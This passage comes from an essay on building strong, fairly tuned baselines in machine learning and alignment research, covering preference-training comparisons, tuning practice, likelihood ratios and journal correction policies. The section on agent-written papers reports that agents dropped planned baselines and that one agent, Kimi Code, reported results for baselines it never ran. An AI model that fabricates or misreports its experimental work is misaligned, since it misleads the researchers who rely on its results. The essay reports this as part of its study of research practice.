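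One real difference between the methods remained. DPO, SimPO and two other methods use only the gap between the two answers' scores, while the other four raise the good answer's score and lower the bad one's separately. With the 8B model, every method that used the gap beat every method that didn't on all the main measures, but the results with a 3B model were mixed.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs per method. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. This is fairly weak evidence that the methods perform equally, because DPO's own scores varied by about 2.3 points between runs, so a variant with similar noise would have needed a lead of roughly six points to be significant. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not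 significant.

SimPO was the only method that differed significantly, and it was 11.5 points worse than DPO. But Li ran it with β at 0.1, while other researchers have used values between 1 and 10, so the result reflects that setting more than SimPO itself.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO went from last place to first, scoring 85.8%, compared with 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Much of its lead over fine-tuning depended on the format of the answers. A more lenient way of reading them lowered SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raised fine-tuning's by 3.9, which shrank the lead from 9.4 points to less than one.

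Ordinary fine-tuning had also beaten DPO and the other main preference methods on the 1.5B model, scoring 54.4% against DPO's 49.1%. A paper on preference training could easily leave out this baseline. The comparison is not quite even, though, because fine-tuning used correct worked solutions, while the preference methods learned from pairs of the model's own answers.

### The best setting and a typical one

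Some researchers tune a new method but leave the baseline at its default settings. In response, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) used Phi-3 Medium to compare DPO and two variants at both their best settings and more typical ones in "A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO".

At their best settings, DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO nearly tied. A reward model scored SimPO's answer higher than DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and DPO's higher on 47.5%. That small lead may be partly luck, because the search covered 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings but only five values of β for DPO.

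The gap widened when Ahrabian and colleagues compared weaker runs, at the 75th percentile of each method's settings. DPO's answer then won on only 44.3% of prompts. Many of the DPO runs had failed to improve on their starting model.

"Better when tuned" and "easier to tune" are therefore separate claims that need different evidence. The near-tie gives little support to the claim that SimPO is better when tuned, but the wider gap supports the claim that it is easier to tune, at least within the ranges that Ahrabian and colleagues searched (1.0 to 2.5 for SimPO's β). If they had included the 0.1 that Li used, a typical SimPO run might have looked much worse. *ξ-DPO* (2026) starts from the premise that SimPO's two settings are hard to choose, and replaces them with one that developers can calculate from the data.

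Reviews of the field can overlook this distinction. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, states that SimPO "consistently outperforms DPO" and recommends it as the default for most users. But in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), SimPO averaged 62.4 on 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 63.4. The researchers trained the same model on the same data with both methods, and they tried a range of settings for SimPO.

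### Did the gain come from the algorithm or the data?

Reinforcement learning methods such as PPO learn from answers the current model has just written. DPO normally learns from a fixed collection of answers, so comparing the two methods changes both the algorithm and the data. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these effects by letting DPO train on fresh answers too. They compared DPO with GRPO, a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B.

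| Training method | Math500 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO on answers written before training | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, with the answer-writing model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, with the answer-writing model updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

If the only baseline had been ordinary DPO, GRPO would have appeared 4.4 points better at mathematics and about 20 points better on each of the other tests. Training DPO on fresh answers closed all of these gaps. DPO's lead over GRPO on the last two tests is less certain, because GRPO scored higher on ArenaHard when a different model judged the answers. In Li's experiments, a method similar to GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on the 1.5B model, but DPO used a fixed set of answers there, so the lack of fresh answers may explain much of that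 lead too.

A controlled 2024 comparison of PPO and DPO on identical preference data has the same problem. PPO was ahead by 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety. DPO was ahead by 2.5 on truthfulness, so a developer who cared most about truthful answers would have had reason to prefer it. Only PPO learned from new answers as well as the shared data, so these modest differences don't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

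*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites the same work for the finding that better preference data improved results by 8%, while choosing PPO over DPO improved them by 2.5%. These gains are not directly comparable, because the researchers looked at 14 datasets but only two algorithms, and the best and worst of 14 options tend to differ more than two options do.

Other evidence suggests that data matters a great deal. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) keeps DPO fixed and changes only the dataset. A smaller mixture selected for quality did better across a range of benchmarks than larger individual datasets. So if a paper introduces both a new training formula and a new dataset, DPO on the new dataset is a more informative baseline than DPO on the old one.

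## How can the strongest baseline be found and built?

A team should plan most of its comparison before it sees any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason to drop a competing method that did too well. In the earlier example, a company's assistant agrees when a customer insists on something false. The company's researchers have an idea they call restatement training, which fine-tunes the model to repeat its first answer, with the evidence for it, before it replies to an objection. All the figures in this example are invented.

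### Write down the claim, then list what could refute it

Before running any experiments, the team writes the sentence it hopes to publish: "On our assistant, restatement training makes the model give in to false objections less often than any other method with the same running cost, and the model accepts correct objections as often as before." It also writes down that the claim fails if a rival method comes within three percentage points on false objections and accepts correct ones about as often. The test set has 1,000 false objections, so two equally good methods whose models each give in about 10% of the time would rarely differ by three points by chance.

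If the team doesn't write down its claim, it could quietly change the claim later. For example, if an instruction turned out to work as well as the new method, the team could change "any other method" to "any other training method" and drop the instruction from the comparison.

The wording of the claim also determines which baselines belong on the list. "On our assistant" rules out switching to a newer model, and "the same running cost" rules out a majority vote over five answers. That leaves instructions, ordinary fine-tuning, DPO and any other methods the team finds in the literature. The baseline people most easily forget is the simplest version of the new idea, which here is an instruction telling the untrained model to restate its first answer and evidence before it replies. If this works, the restating is useful but the training may be unnecessary. The team also adds a trivial rule,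 "never change your answer", under which the assistant never gives in but also rejects every correct objection.

### Search by problem, not by method

Researchers know their own family of methods best. A team that thinks of its work as fine-tuning will find other fine-tuning papers, but it could miss the question-rewriting prompt that Dubois and colleagues tested against the same failure. Others may also have studied the problem under another name, such as resistance to persuasion.

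*LINEAGE* provides some evidence on how to search. The benchmark covers 121,048 AI conference papers from 2018 to 2025 and links papers to the earlier methods they used as baselines. A search tool has to find the papers linked to a given one, including later papers that used it as a baseline and papers several links away. Searching with a paper's title and abstract generally worked best. With tools that match texts by meaning, searching with a sentence about the problem found 30% of the linked papers in the top 20 results, compared with 18% for a sentence about the technique and 7% for keywords for the technique. The team should therefore search for "model abandons a correct answer when the user objects" before "restatement fine-tuning".

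The best of the 19 tools found only 31.9% of the linked papers in its top 20 results, and 35.9% of the directly linked ones. Google Scholar found 7.6%, and GPT-5.4 with online search found 7.2%. These two had a harder task, because the best tool searched a fixed collection that contained all the right answers.

*AgentExpt* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that suggests baselines for a research idea. The tool represents each known method by its own description and a summary of why later papers used it. A language model then reorders the suggestions, partly by how often earlier papers used each method with a relevant dataset. On average, the top 20 suggestions included 45% of the baselines a paper had used. For 69% of papers, at least one of those baselines was in the top ten.

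These scores measure agreement with the baselines researchers chose, which may not be the ones they should have chosen. If papers on neural recommenders leave out nearest-neighbour methods, a tool trained on those papers will tend to leave them out too. Li and colleagues warn that their approach can favour established methods. It also can't suggest an instruction that nobody has published. Such tools can add baselines to a list, but they can't show that the list is complete.

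### Reproduce the rival, then tune it

Suppose the search turns up a published form of consistency training. The team first runs its own implementation on the original model and test to check that it matches the published score. If the paper reports 75% and the team gets 66%, the implementation probably has a mistake, such as the wrong chat template. The team would be unlikely to notice this mistake on its own data, where it has no published score to compare with.

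Matching the published score shows that the copy works like the original, but the original may have had poor settings. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) point out in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* that reproducing a result by rerunning someone's code doesn't show that the method was set up properly. The team therefore tunes every method again on its own task, with 30 tries each, or 30 wordings if the method is an instruction.

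Settings that work well on one task may not work well on another. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, tried 100 settings for each of four optimizers on eight tasks. For every optimizer, each of the 100 settings did at least 16.9% worse on at least one task than the best setting for that task. Luck explains some of this gap, because they ran each setting only once per task.

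A comparison can be unfair even when each method gets the same number of tuning tries, if the range of settings is poor. Dahl and colleagues compared two ranges for AdamW, one entirely inside the other. With 20 tries, an image model typically had an error of 22.0% using the narrow range and 23.6% using the wide one, because 20 tries were too few to find the good settings in the wide range. Both ranges would have looked reasonable beforehand, so a team could weaken a baseline this way without noticing. It is safer to start from the range that the baseline's inventors used and extend it if the best value lies at the edge.

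The methods also need to be tuned for the same goal. Researchers who want the best possible score usually train for longer than they need to. In one experiment by Dahl and colleagues, planning the AdamW run with 20% fewer steps raised its error only from 22.6% to 22.7%. A new optimizer that needed 20% fewer steps than the longer run would therefore look faster than AdamW without being faster.

### Choose the main rival before the final test

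The team uses validation data to choose the best setting for each method, and then to choose the strongest rival, as in the toolbox test of sparse autoencoders. Before using the test set, the team sends its code, settings and validation scores to the inventors of consistency training and gives them two weeks to suggest improvements.

The inventors' experience can reveal problems that a search over settings would miss. Rendle and colleagues give examples such as shuffling the training data, choosing the starting values and stopping early. An expert may find these too obvious to mention, while a newcomer may not know about them. The inventors also want their method to do well, which helps offset the team's interest in its own method. Suppose their advice cuts the rate at which the model gives in from 19% to 15%.

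The restating instruction has no inventor outside the team who would defend it, so the team could ask a colleague from another project to write the 30 wordings and credit that person if the instruction performs best.

| Method | Gives in to false objections (validation) | Accepts correct objections (validation) | Gives in to false objections (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 46% | 88% | 47% |
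| Never change the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Instruction to check the customer's claim | 24% | 86% | not run |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 74% | not run |
| Consistency training | 15% | 86% | not run |
| Instruction to restate the answer | 13% | 87% | 14% |
| *Restatement training* | 10% | 87% | 12% |

The restating instruction is the strongest baseline under which the model still accepts correct objections. On the test set, the model gives in only two points more often with the instruction than with the new method. This is short of the three-point margin the team had set, so the claim fails. The instruction recovers (47 − 14) / (47 − 12), or 94%, of the new method's gain. If the team had left it out, the strongest baseline would have been consistency training, which was five points behind on the validation data, and the team would probably have reported a clear win.

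The paper should then list every rival method the team considered and explain why it did not run some of them. For those it ran, the paper should give the range of settings, the number of tries, the cost and any failed runs. A reader who thinks of a better baseline can then check whether the team has already tried it.

The team should also report how long it worked on restatement training before the formal comparison. Three months of adjustments count as tuning, even if each method later gets 30 tries. Dahl and colleagues think this effort is nearly impossible to measure, so they recommend testing methods on new tasks. If the adjustments suited only the original task, the method's advantage should shrink on new ones. The team could repeat the final test on a second model that it had not used during development.

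### Why care by each team is not enough

Researchers can follow much of this advice and still publish weak baselines for years. Rendle and colleagues found an example in MovieLens 10M, a collection of ten million film ratings used to test recommender systems. Researchers hide some of the ratings and measure the error in a system's predictions of them. Newer methods seemed to improve steadily on matrix factorisation, an older method that represents each user and film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match.

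| Method | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, as reported in papers on newer methods | 0.8197 |
| Best newer method, from 2017 | 0.7634 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, set up by Rendle and colleagues | 0.7633 |
| The same method with additions from about a decade earlier | 0.7485 |

With a good set-up, the old method tied with the best new one. The additions, such as accounting for the date of each rating, then lowered the error by another 0.015. New methods had lowered it by 0.018 between 2013 and 2017. The best version had extra information about which films people had rated in the test data, though not the ratings themselves. Rendle and colleagues report that similar models did slightly worse without it. They did not retune the newer methods, which might also have improved.

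The earlier papers had generally followed good practice by searching over settings, using public data and reporting statistical significance. One gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for Bayesian matrix factorisation, but this measures only how much results vary within one set-up, and a better set-up lowered the error by about 0.056. Papers had also reported errors of 0.8256 and 0.803 for essentially the same method under two names, which was a warning sign.

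The Netflix Prize was a public contest to reduce the error of Netflix's recommender by 10%. Contestants there, by contrast, kept improving basic matrix factorisation, and its error on the public test fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. The leading entries took a year, from 2007 to 2008, to improve by about as much. Contestants benefited from any reduction in error, even if it came from an old method, whereas a researcher who improves an old method's MovieLens score has little to publish.

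Both MovieLens and the Netflix Prize were shared tests with clear rules, so a shared test alone doesn't produce strong baselines. People also need a reason to improve old methods, and it probably helps if they know those methods well. Koren had introduced two of the older methods that the 2019 paper revived, and Rendle had written the software that ran them.

### Baselines held by a third party

The paper that introduces a training algorithm is usually the main evidence that the algorithm works, and its authors choose the baselines. Dahl and colleagues call this a conflict of interest and think it can distort a comparison even when everyone acts in good faith. Later studies by others have not settled which algorithm is best, partly because supporters of a losing method can always object to how someone else ran it.

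Dahl and colleagues therefore proposed a competition called AlgoPerf, run by a working group at MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Competitors submit an algorithm together with a procedure for tuning it, so they are responsible for any poor settings. Every submission runs on the same hardware, and its score depends on how quickly it reaches a fixed level of accuracy on eight tasks. The organisers also use altered versions of the tasks to discourage algorithms that suit only the originals. They built the starting baselines from eight existing optimizers, using tens of thousands of tuning runs, far more than most teams could run for one paper.

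A similar body for alignment could maintain well-tuned prompts, filters and fine-tuned models for a few common problems, and publish anyone's improvements to them. Sycophancy would be a good place to start, because many teams already work on it and the tests don't take much computing power. Jailbreaks would be harder, because the organisers would have to choose a threat model and keep updating the attacks. Organisers may have their own methods in the competition, so they would need to publish their tuning records like everyone else.

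### Can AI agents build the baseline?

An AI agent can provide an independent baseline at much lower cost. In October 2026, Ellington and colleagues tested this on 36 prediction tasks from studies in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep learning method. Claude Opus 5 received the training data and could run one script, for up to 30 minutes, on an ordinary processor. It had no web access or pretrained models. Ellington and colleagues repeated this five times per task and calculated simple baseline strength, their version of the share of the gain recovered. It measures gains from a trivial predictor, such as one that always guesses the average:

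strength = (agent's baseline − trivial predictor) / (published method − trivial predictor)

A strength of 1 means that the agent's baseline matches the published method.

The median strength across the 36 tasks was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the agent's typical baseline matched or beat the published method. Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced no usable predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but doesn't change the median.

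A baseline with a strength close to 1 can still have a much larger error than the published method. When predicting the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor had an error of 11.206 and the published method had an error of 0.254. A baseline with a strength of 95.5% would have an error of about 0.75, nearly three times that of the published method. The baselines were also not always simple. The prompt asked only for a "reasonable" one, and 47 of the 157 scripts that produced scores used PyTorch, a neural network library.

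The documentation gave the agent the published result, which was the score to beat, for at least 23 of the tasks. The agent didn't have the test answers, and a check of its scripts found no sign that they used the published scores. Ellington and colleagues also ran nine tasks, four of them from the main set, without the documentation and with the scores in the paper's text masked. The median strength was 88% with the full paper and 82% with no text from the paper. The agent could evidently build a good baseline without seeing the published score, although Claude Opus 5 may have seen some of the studies during training.

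All the studies had public data, so the results may not apply to studies with private data. Ellington and colleagues also took the deep learning scores from the papers without rerunning the methods. None of the tasks concerned alignment. The alignment problem most like them is training a probe or text classifier on labelled examples, and an agent could probably already build a useful baseline for that. Baselines for steering or preference training take more computing power, but Anthropic's agents built a well-tuned fine-tuning baseline in the sycophancy experiment described earlier.

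Agents have done worse when they had to choose the baselines for their own papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, from May 2026, examines 117 computer science papers that three agents wrote from start to finish. The agents tended to choose older baselines, even when they named newer ones in their own related-work sections. Their instructions told them to read the newest papers first, include a strong or recent baseline, and put equal effort into every baseline. In about 24% of the papers, the agent departed from its own plan, for instance by leaving out a planned baseline or ablation. One agent, Kimi Code, reported results for baselines it had never run.

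These agents used older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, so current models may choose better baselines. But they also had to develop a new method and choose the baselines to compare it with, whereas Ellington and colleagues asked their agent only for a baseline, on a task that someone else had already defined. A team could therefore give the baseline to a separate agent that has no part in developing the new method, and check that agent's code and logs before relying on the score.

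## What may be claimed when an existing method already gets the result?

In a fair comparison, a new method often performs about as well as a simpler one. The team then can't claim that its method is better, but a narrower claim may still be true, and the team has to work out which one its evidence supports.

### How strongly does a result support a claim?

A result is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

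LR = P(result, if the new ingredient matters) / P(result, if it does not)

The odds after the experiment are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

A hypothetical steering method called Candour cuts a model's rate of sycophantic answers from 40% to 12%. Its new ingredient is a special way of finding the direction to steer in. Its inventors think a drop this large had a 60% chance if the ingredient matters and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 12, so someone who started with even odds should be 92% confident that the ingredient matters.

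Then a colleague gets the rate down to 14% with a good prompt, which shows that a large drop on this test takes no special technique. Cruder steering might well have produced one too. If the inventors raise their 5% to 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2 and their confidence to 55%. If they raise it to 60%, the ratio is 1, and the drop is not evidence for or against the ingredient.

These probabilities are guesses, but any rise in the second one moves the ratio towards 1. The prompt's success doesn't show that the ingredient is useless. Aspirin and ibuprofen can both relieve a headache, through different active ingredients. An ablation would test the ingredient more directly. If steering in a direction found the ordinary way left the rate at 30%, the inventors could claim that the ingredient improves steering, because that gap would be likely if the ingredient matters and unlikely otherwise. They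 still couldn't claim that people with a good prompt need steering.

### No clear difference is not the same as no difference

Suppose each method answered 500 questions.

| Condition | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|
| Untreated model | 40% |
| Good prompt | 14% |
| Candour | 12% |
| Candour and the prompt together | 6% |

The prompt recovers 26/28, or 93%, of Candour's gain. With samples of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% upwards, so we can safely say the prompt gets most of the gain.

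It is less clear which method is better. The standard error of the difference between two rates is

√[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

For rates of 12% and 14% and *n* = 500, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points. The 95% interval for Candour's lead is therefore 2 ± 4.2, or about −2 to +6 points. Since the interval includes zero, these results don't show that Candour is better.

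They haven't shown that the methods are equally good either. To show that, they would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, and the whole interval would have to fit within that margin. An interval that reaches +6 doesn't fit within a margin of three points. If the observed difference stayed at two points, they would need about 2,200 questions per method to rule out zero and about 8,700 to bring the interval within the margin. With 8,700, the interval would run from 1 to 3 points, so Candour would be reliably better than the prompt, but by too little to matter.

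Testing both methods on the same 500 questions usually narrows the interval without requiring more questions. If 45 of the questions that Candour got wrong were among the 70 that the prompt got wrong, the interval would shrink to about −0.5 to +4.5. It would still include zero, so the comparison would remain inconclusive.

In a study of methods for classifying linked documents, Podstawski warns that "a non-significant difference is not evidence of equivalence". On one dataset, where scores varied a great deal from run to run, a low-compute method trailed the best language-model method by 8.0 points, but the gap was not statistically significant. On another, where scores barely varied, a different low-compute method trailed by only 0.8 points, and that gap was significant.

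Given its interval, Candour is unlikely to be more than about two points worse than the prompt, so with a three-point margin its inventors can claim that it isn't meaningfully worse. Drug researchers call this non-inferiority. The prompt doesn't pass the same test, because it could be six points worse than Candour.

The bottom row is the best result for Candour. Adding Candour to the prompt cuts the rate from 14% to 6%, and the 95% interval for that drop is about 4 to 12 points, which supports the claim that Candour "adds about 8 points to a prompt". The prompt alone lowers the untreated rate by 26 points, Candour alone by 28, and the two together by 34. They therefore seem to fix mostly the same failures, with an overlap of about 20 points, and Candour also fixes some that the prompt misses. This doesn't show that Candour is the best thing to add. Ordinary fine-tuning might also cut the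 prompt's rate by eight points, and the inventors would have to try it before recommending Candour over it.

### Which claims can survive?

Mark Kurzeja and a colleague at Google DeepMind faced this situation with BiDPO, which trains steering vectors on preference pairs. On the first version of Gemini 1.5, it raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% while mostly preserving the model's other abilities. On the second version, prompts worked much better, BiDPO no longer beat them, and the project ended.

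They call the result "largely negative" in their write-up but keep two narrower claims, that BiDPO seems effective and that it needs few examples. They also doubt whether TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, which weakens the case both for and against BiDPO. They remain hopeful about a version that steers only under certain conditions, but present it as a direction for research.

The table lists eight claims that a method can still earn after a rival has matched its headline result.

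| Claim | Experiment that would earn it |
|---|---|
| It costs less | Bring both methods to the same sycophancy rate, then count all the costs of each |
| It does less damage to other abilities | At the same sycophancy rate, compare general ability and willingness to accept correct objections |
| It works more widely | Fix the settings of both methods, then test them on models, languages or tasks that nobody used for tuning |
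| It is more robust | Have the same people attack both methods, with equal time and attacks designed for each |
| It works where the rival can't | Name a real setting that rules out the rival, and beat the best method that remains |
| It adds to the rival | Test neither method, each alone and both together, as well as the rival with another simple addition |
| It explains something | Test a prediction that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong |
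| It confirms an earlier finding | Repeat the earlier test as closely as possible, then on a new model or new data |

Cost claims often omit upfront costs. McGreivy and Hakim point out that speed comparisons in their field leave out generating data and training the network. Suppose that Candour costs $500 to set up, while the prompt adds 200 tokens to every request at $0.10 per million tokens. The prompt costs $0.00002 per request, so Candour saves money only after 25 million requests. A large company might reach that number quickly, but most users never would.

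Less damage to other abilities can be a better argument for a new method than a larger gain on the main measure, as it was for ACT against ordinary fine-tuning. Two methods that tie on the original test can also differ in how well they generalize, as Pan and Wang's filter and the simple classifier did on French and Russian questions.

When a claim depends on the setting, the paper has to specify the setting. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024) makes this point about the phrase "state of the art", which can refer to two different records because researchers test some language models after fine-tuning them for a task and others with only a few examples in the prompt. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with a few examples, while RoBERTa, an earlier fine-tuned model, averaged 84.6. GPT-3 could still have been the better choice for someone with no training data, but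 that claim is narrower than having the best score, and it needs a comparison with other methods that use no training data.

The setting also has to occur in practice. In the earlier example of steering with sparse autoencoders, a user overriding the prompt would count if the inventors tested that case.

An explanation can be correct even if the method based on it isn't the best. Suppose the explanation is that Candour weakens the model's response to how confident the user sounds. Then Candour should help more when users sound certain than when they sound hesitant, and steering by the same amount in a random direction shouldn't help much. If the random direction also brought the rate down to 15%, that would be evidence against the explanation, even though Candour still worked.

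The inventors might instead discover that an earlier paper already proposed nearly the same method. They would lose their claim to novelty, but their experiments would be an independent test of the earlier work. Such tests are valuable in alignment, where none of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot study cited an independent replication.

Searching for a claim that survives can produce a false result. Suppose Candour is no better than the prompt in any of eight respects, and its inventors run a separate test for each at the usual 95% level. If the tests are independent, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will show a significant advantage by luck. The inventors should treat a claim they find this way as a hypothesis, test it once on fresh questions, and state in the paper what they originally set out to show.

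### Rewording the paper

Suppose Candour's inventors had drafted their paper before trying the prompt. Its title was "Candour: State-of-the-Art Sycophancy Reduction by Steering". Its abstract reported a drop from 40% to 12%, and its conclusion recommended steering as the most effective remedy. The table shows how they could reword the title, abstract and conclusion, depending on which claim their evidence supported. The results for correct objections and for other languages are also invented.

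| Surviving claim | Title | Abstract | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds to a prompt | "Steering Reduces Sycophancy Further When Added to a Prompt" | "A tuned prompt cuts sycophantic answers from 40% to 14%. Adding Candour cuts them to 6%." | "Developers who already use a prompt can expect about 8 points more on questions like these." |
| It does less damage | "Steering Makes a Model Less Stubborn Than an Anti-Sycophancy Prompt Does" | "We found no clear difference in sycophancy (12% and 14%), but the model accepted 87% of correct objections with Candour and 79% with the prompt." | "Candour is the better choice where users are often right to object." |
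| It works more widely | "A Steering Method for Sycophancy That Carries Over to New Languages" | "In English, Candour had no clear advantage over a tuned prompt. In four languages we did not use for tuning, the rates were 15% and 27%." | "We recommend Candour for multilingual assistants. For English alone, we would try a prompt first." |

Each abstract includes the prompt's result, so someone who reads only the abstract learns that a simple competing method exists. The three fluid-dynamics papers instead put a weak baseline in the abstract and a stronger one later in the paper.

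The new wording also avoids saying that Candour "matches" the prompt in English. That would claim equivalence, which 500 questions can't support. Giving the difference and its interval is better because readers can then apply their own margin.

### What do journals and conferences ask for?

Official guidance mostly supports narrowing a claim in this way. The clearest example is the *Acceptance Criteria* of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that asks reviewers whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested in the findings. If the claims go beyond the evidence, authors can either run more experiments or reduce the claims. Reviewers may not reject a paper because its method isn't the best or isn't new enough, but TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* let them reject one that wrongly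 claims to be new.

The large machine-learning conferences also want papers to be significant and original, but they define both broadly. NeurIPS tells reviewers in its 2026 guidelines that originality doesn't require a new method. New insight into existing methods, or an improvement in efficiency or fairness, is "equally valuable". Under significance, it also asks whether the work handles a difficult task better than previous work, so outperforming existing methods still helps. ICML asks reviewers to rate soundness separately from impact, since how exciting a paper is doesn't determine whether it is correct, and to check whether the empirical claims follow from the results.

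In its 2026 reviewer guide, ICLR tells reviewers that failing to achieve the best results is not by itself a reason to reject a paper. But as an example of good reviewing, the guide includes a review that recommends rejection partly because of an unfair baseline. Every method in the reviewed paper was given the same step size (a setting for how fast it learns), and the reviewer suspects that this value happened to suit the new method.

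This advice responds to a habit in peer review. In 2021, *Reviewing Advice* from ACL, a leading conference on language processing, noted that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the best result. It told reviewers not to reject papers for that reason alone, and not to accept papers just because their results were better. We can't tell from the guidance whether reviewers follow it, though, and an author who expects the old habit still has a reason to pick an easy baseline.

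Conferences differ on which recent work authors must compare their method with. ICLR exempts anything published in the two months before the deadline, as well as work that exists only as a preprint. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook treats preprints and published papers alike. Work that appeared online after 1 March 2026 counts as contemporaneous, so reviewers won't reject a paper for comparing badly with it, but authors should still run the comparison where they can.

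A rival method in a January preprint could therefore count against a paper at NeurIPS but not at ICLR. The difference matters in alignment because strong baselines, such as open consultancy, have first appeared in blog posts. These rules concern fairness to authors, but a developer choosing a method has no reason to care whether the better one passed peer review. An author who knows of an unpublished rival should therefore include it as a baseline anyway.

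### When the rival turns up after publication

ICML has reviewers judge missing references by asking whether including them would change the paper's conclusions. Authors can also use this test after publication. If a rival method came out after the paper, the paper needs no correction because it was correct when written. If the rival was already available but the paper claimed only that its own method works, adding a reference to the online version is enough.

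A paper needs a correction if the rival was available and the paper claimed that its method was better than existing ones or the first to get the result. The abstract is wrong, and the title should also change if it makes the same claim. Some authors have made such changes voluntarily. Subhash and Josh retitled their post on sparse autoencoder probes, and Anthropic's team removed "reliably" from the title of its study of automated researchers. A badly run baseline also needs correcting, even if the paper's method still wins, because readers may copy the number into later comparisons.

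Critics can point out a competitive existing method even after a paper has won an award. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe two cases from ICML. A prize-winning 2022 paper claimed that training on a small artificial dataset, condensed from the real one, protects people's privacy. Critics replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline and was worse than a standard one. In 2023, a paper on an optimizer that needs no learning rate won a prize. Francesco Orabona responded that its core contribution was eight years old and that stronger guarantees already existed. Orabona is a coauthor of *Position*, so its account of this second case isn't independent.

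In a third case, someone found that a new optimizer had beaten a badly tuned baseline. They posted the finding on Twitter but never wrote it up, saying that researchers wouldn't value such a publication. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes and that each probably has two sides. Still, the cases show how a paper's claim can stay in the official record while the evidence against it is elsewhere.

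Conference rules make some corrections difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the largest conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a published paper and can't force authors to withdraw one. NeurIPS lets authors edit the title and abstract of an accepted paper only if the changes aren't substantial, and it allows minor changes for a short time after the conference. Read strictly, the limit on title edits could prevent Candour's inventors from using any of the titles in the table above. For its 2027 conference, ICLR bars title changes between the submission deadline and the end of the discussion with reviewers, so a team that learns of a rival during review would have to wait to change its title.

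If a paper published in TMLR missed a baseline, the journal's editors can approve changes to it. The authors list any significant changes in a section called "Post-Publication Changes", and readers can see every earlier version. TMLR can also retract a paper whose findings are unreliable, even if the error was honest. Retraction seems too severe for a missed baseline if the measurements are correct and only the comparison is incomplete. For a conference paper, authors can revise the preprint and put a note at the top of their code page, but someone who downloads the conference's version won't see either.

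Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Critics would submit their critiques for peer review, the original authors could respond, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, constructive and about something important. They would reject a critique that only disputed who deserved credit, so pointing out that a paper overlooked an existing method would qualify only if it changed what readers should believe about the paper's own method.

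The proposal goes beyond checking whether results can be reproduced, which matters for baselines because an experiment with a weak baseline may reproduce perfectly. To the objection that such a track would attract petty or hostile submissions, Schaeffer and colleagues answer that its reviewing standards would keep these out. They also acknowledge that a critique can be wrong. In one case, critics reported that a defence against altered images was not robust, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A critic's baseline therefore needs the same care as anyone else's, and the original authors should have a chance to check it before publication.

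In 2026, NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track, which its *MLRC 2026* describes as the first dedicated venue for reproducibility work at a major machine-learning conference. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes confirmations and partial replications as well as failures, so a team whose method turned out not to be new could submit its results there. However, the journal TMLR must accept each paper first, and the call covers only claims published since 2025. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, runs a smaller challenge that asks participants to examine how strong baselines are, including random and trivial ones.

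### Should failing to beat a baseline sink a paper?

There is a reasonable case for requiring a new method to beat the best alternative. Schaeffer and colleagues note that NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025 and that there aren't enough qualified reviewers. Readers' time is limited too, and later researchers may have to study each new method and compare it with their own. If a prompt does the same job as Candour, most people would lose nothing by never hearing of Candour. The requirement is also simple for reviewers to apply.

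But the rule would also distort published results. Suppose Candour really is two points better than the prompt, and many teams test this with 500 questions per method. Only a lead of at least 4.2 points would be statistically significant, and about 15% of the teams would get one by luck. If journals published only those teams, the average published lead would be about 5.3 points, more than twice the true value. The other 85% of teams would publish nothing, or try again with a weaker prompt.

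The rule would also punish authors for adding a strong baseline when a reviewer asks for one. A team that expects a tie to lead to rejection does better to leave the baseline out and hope nobody notices. NeurIPS tells reviewers to generally reward authors for being open about limitations, but that advice has little effect if reviewers then reject the paper for the limitation it admits.

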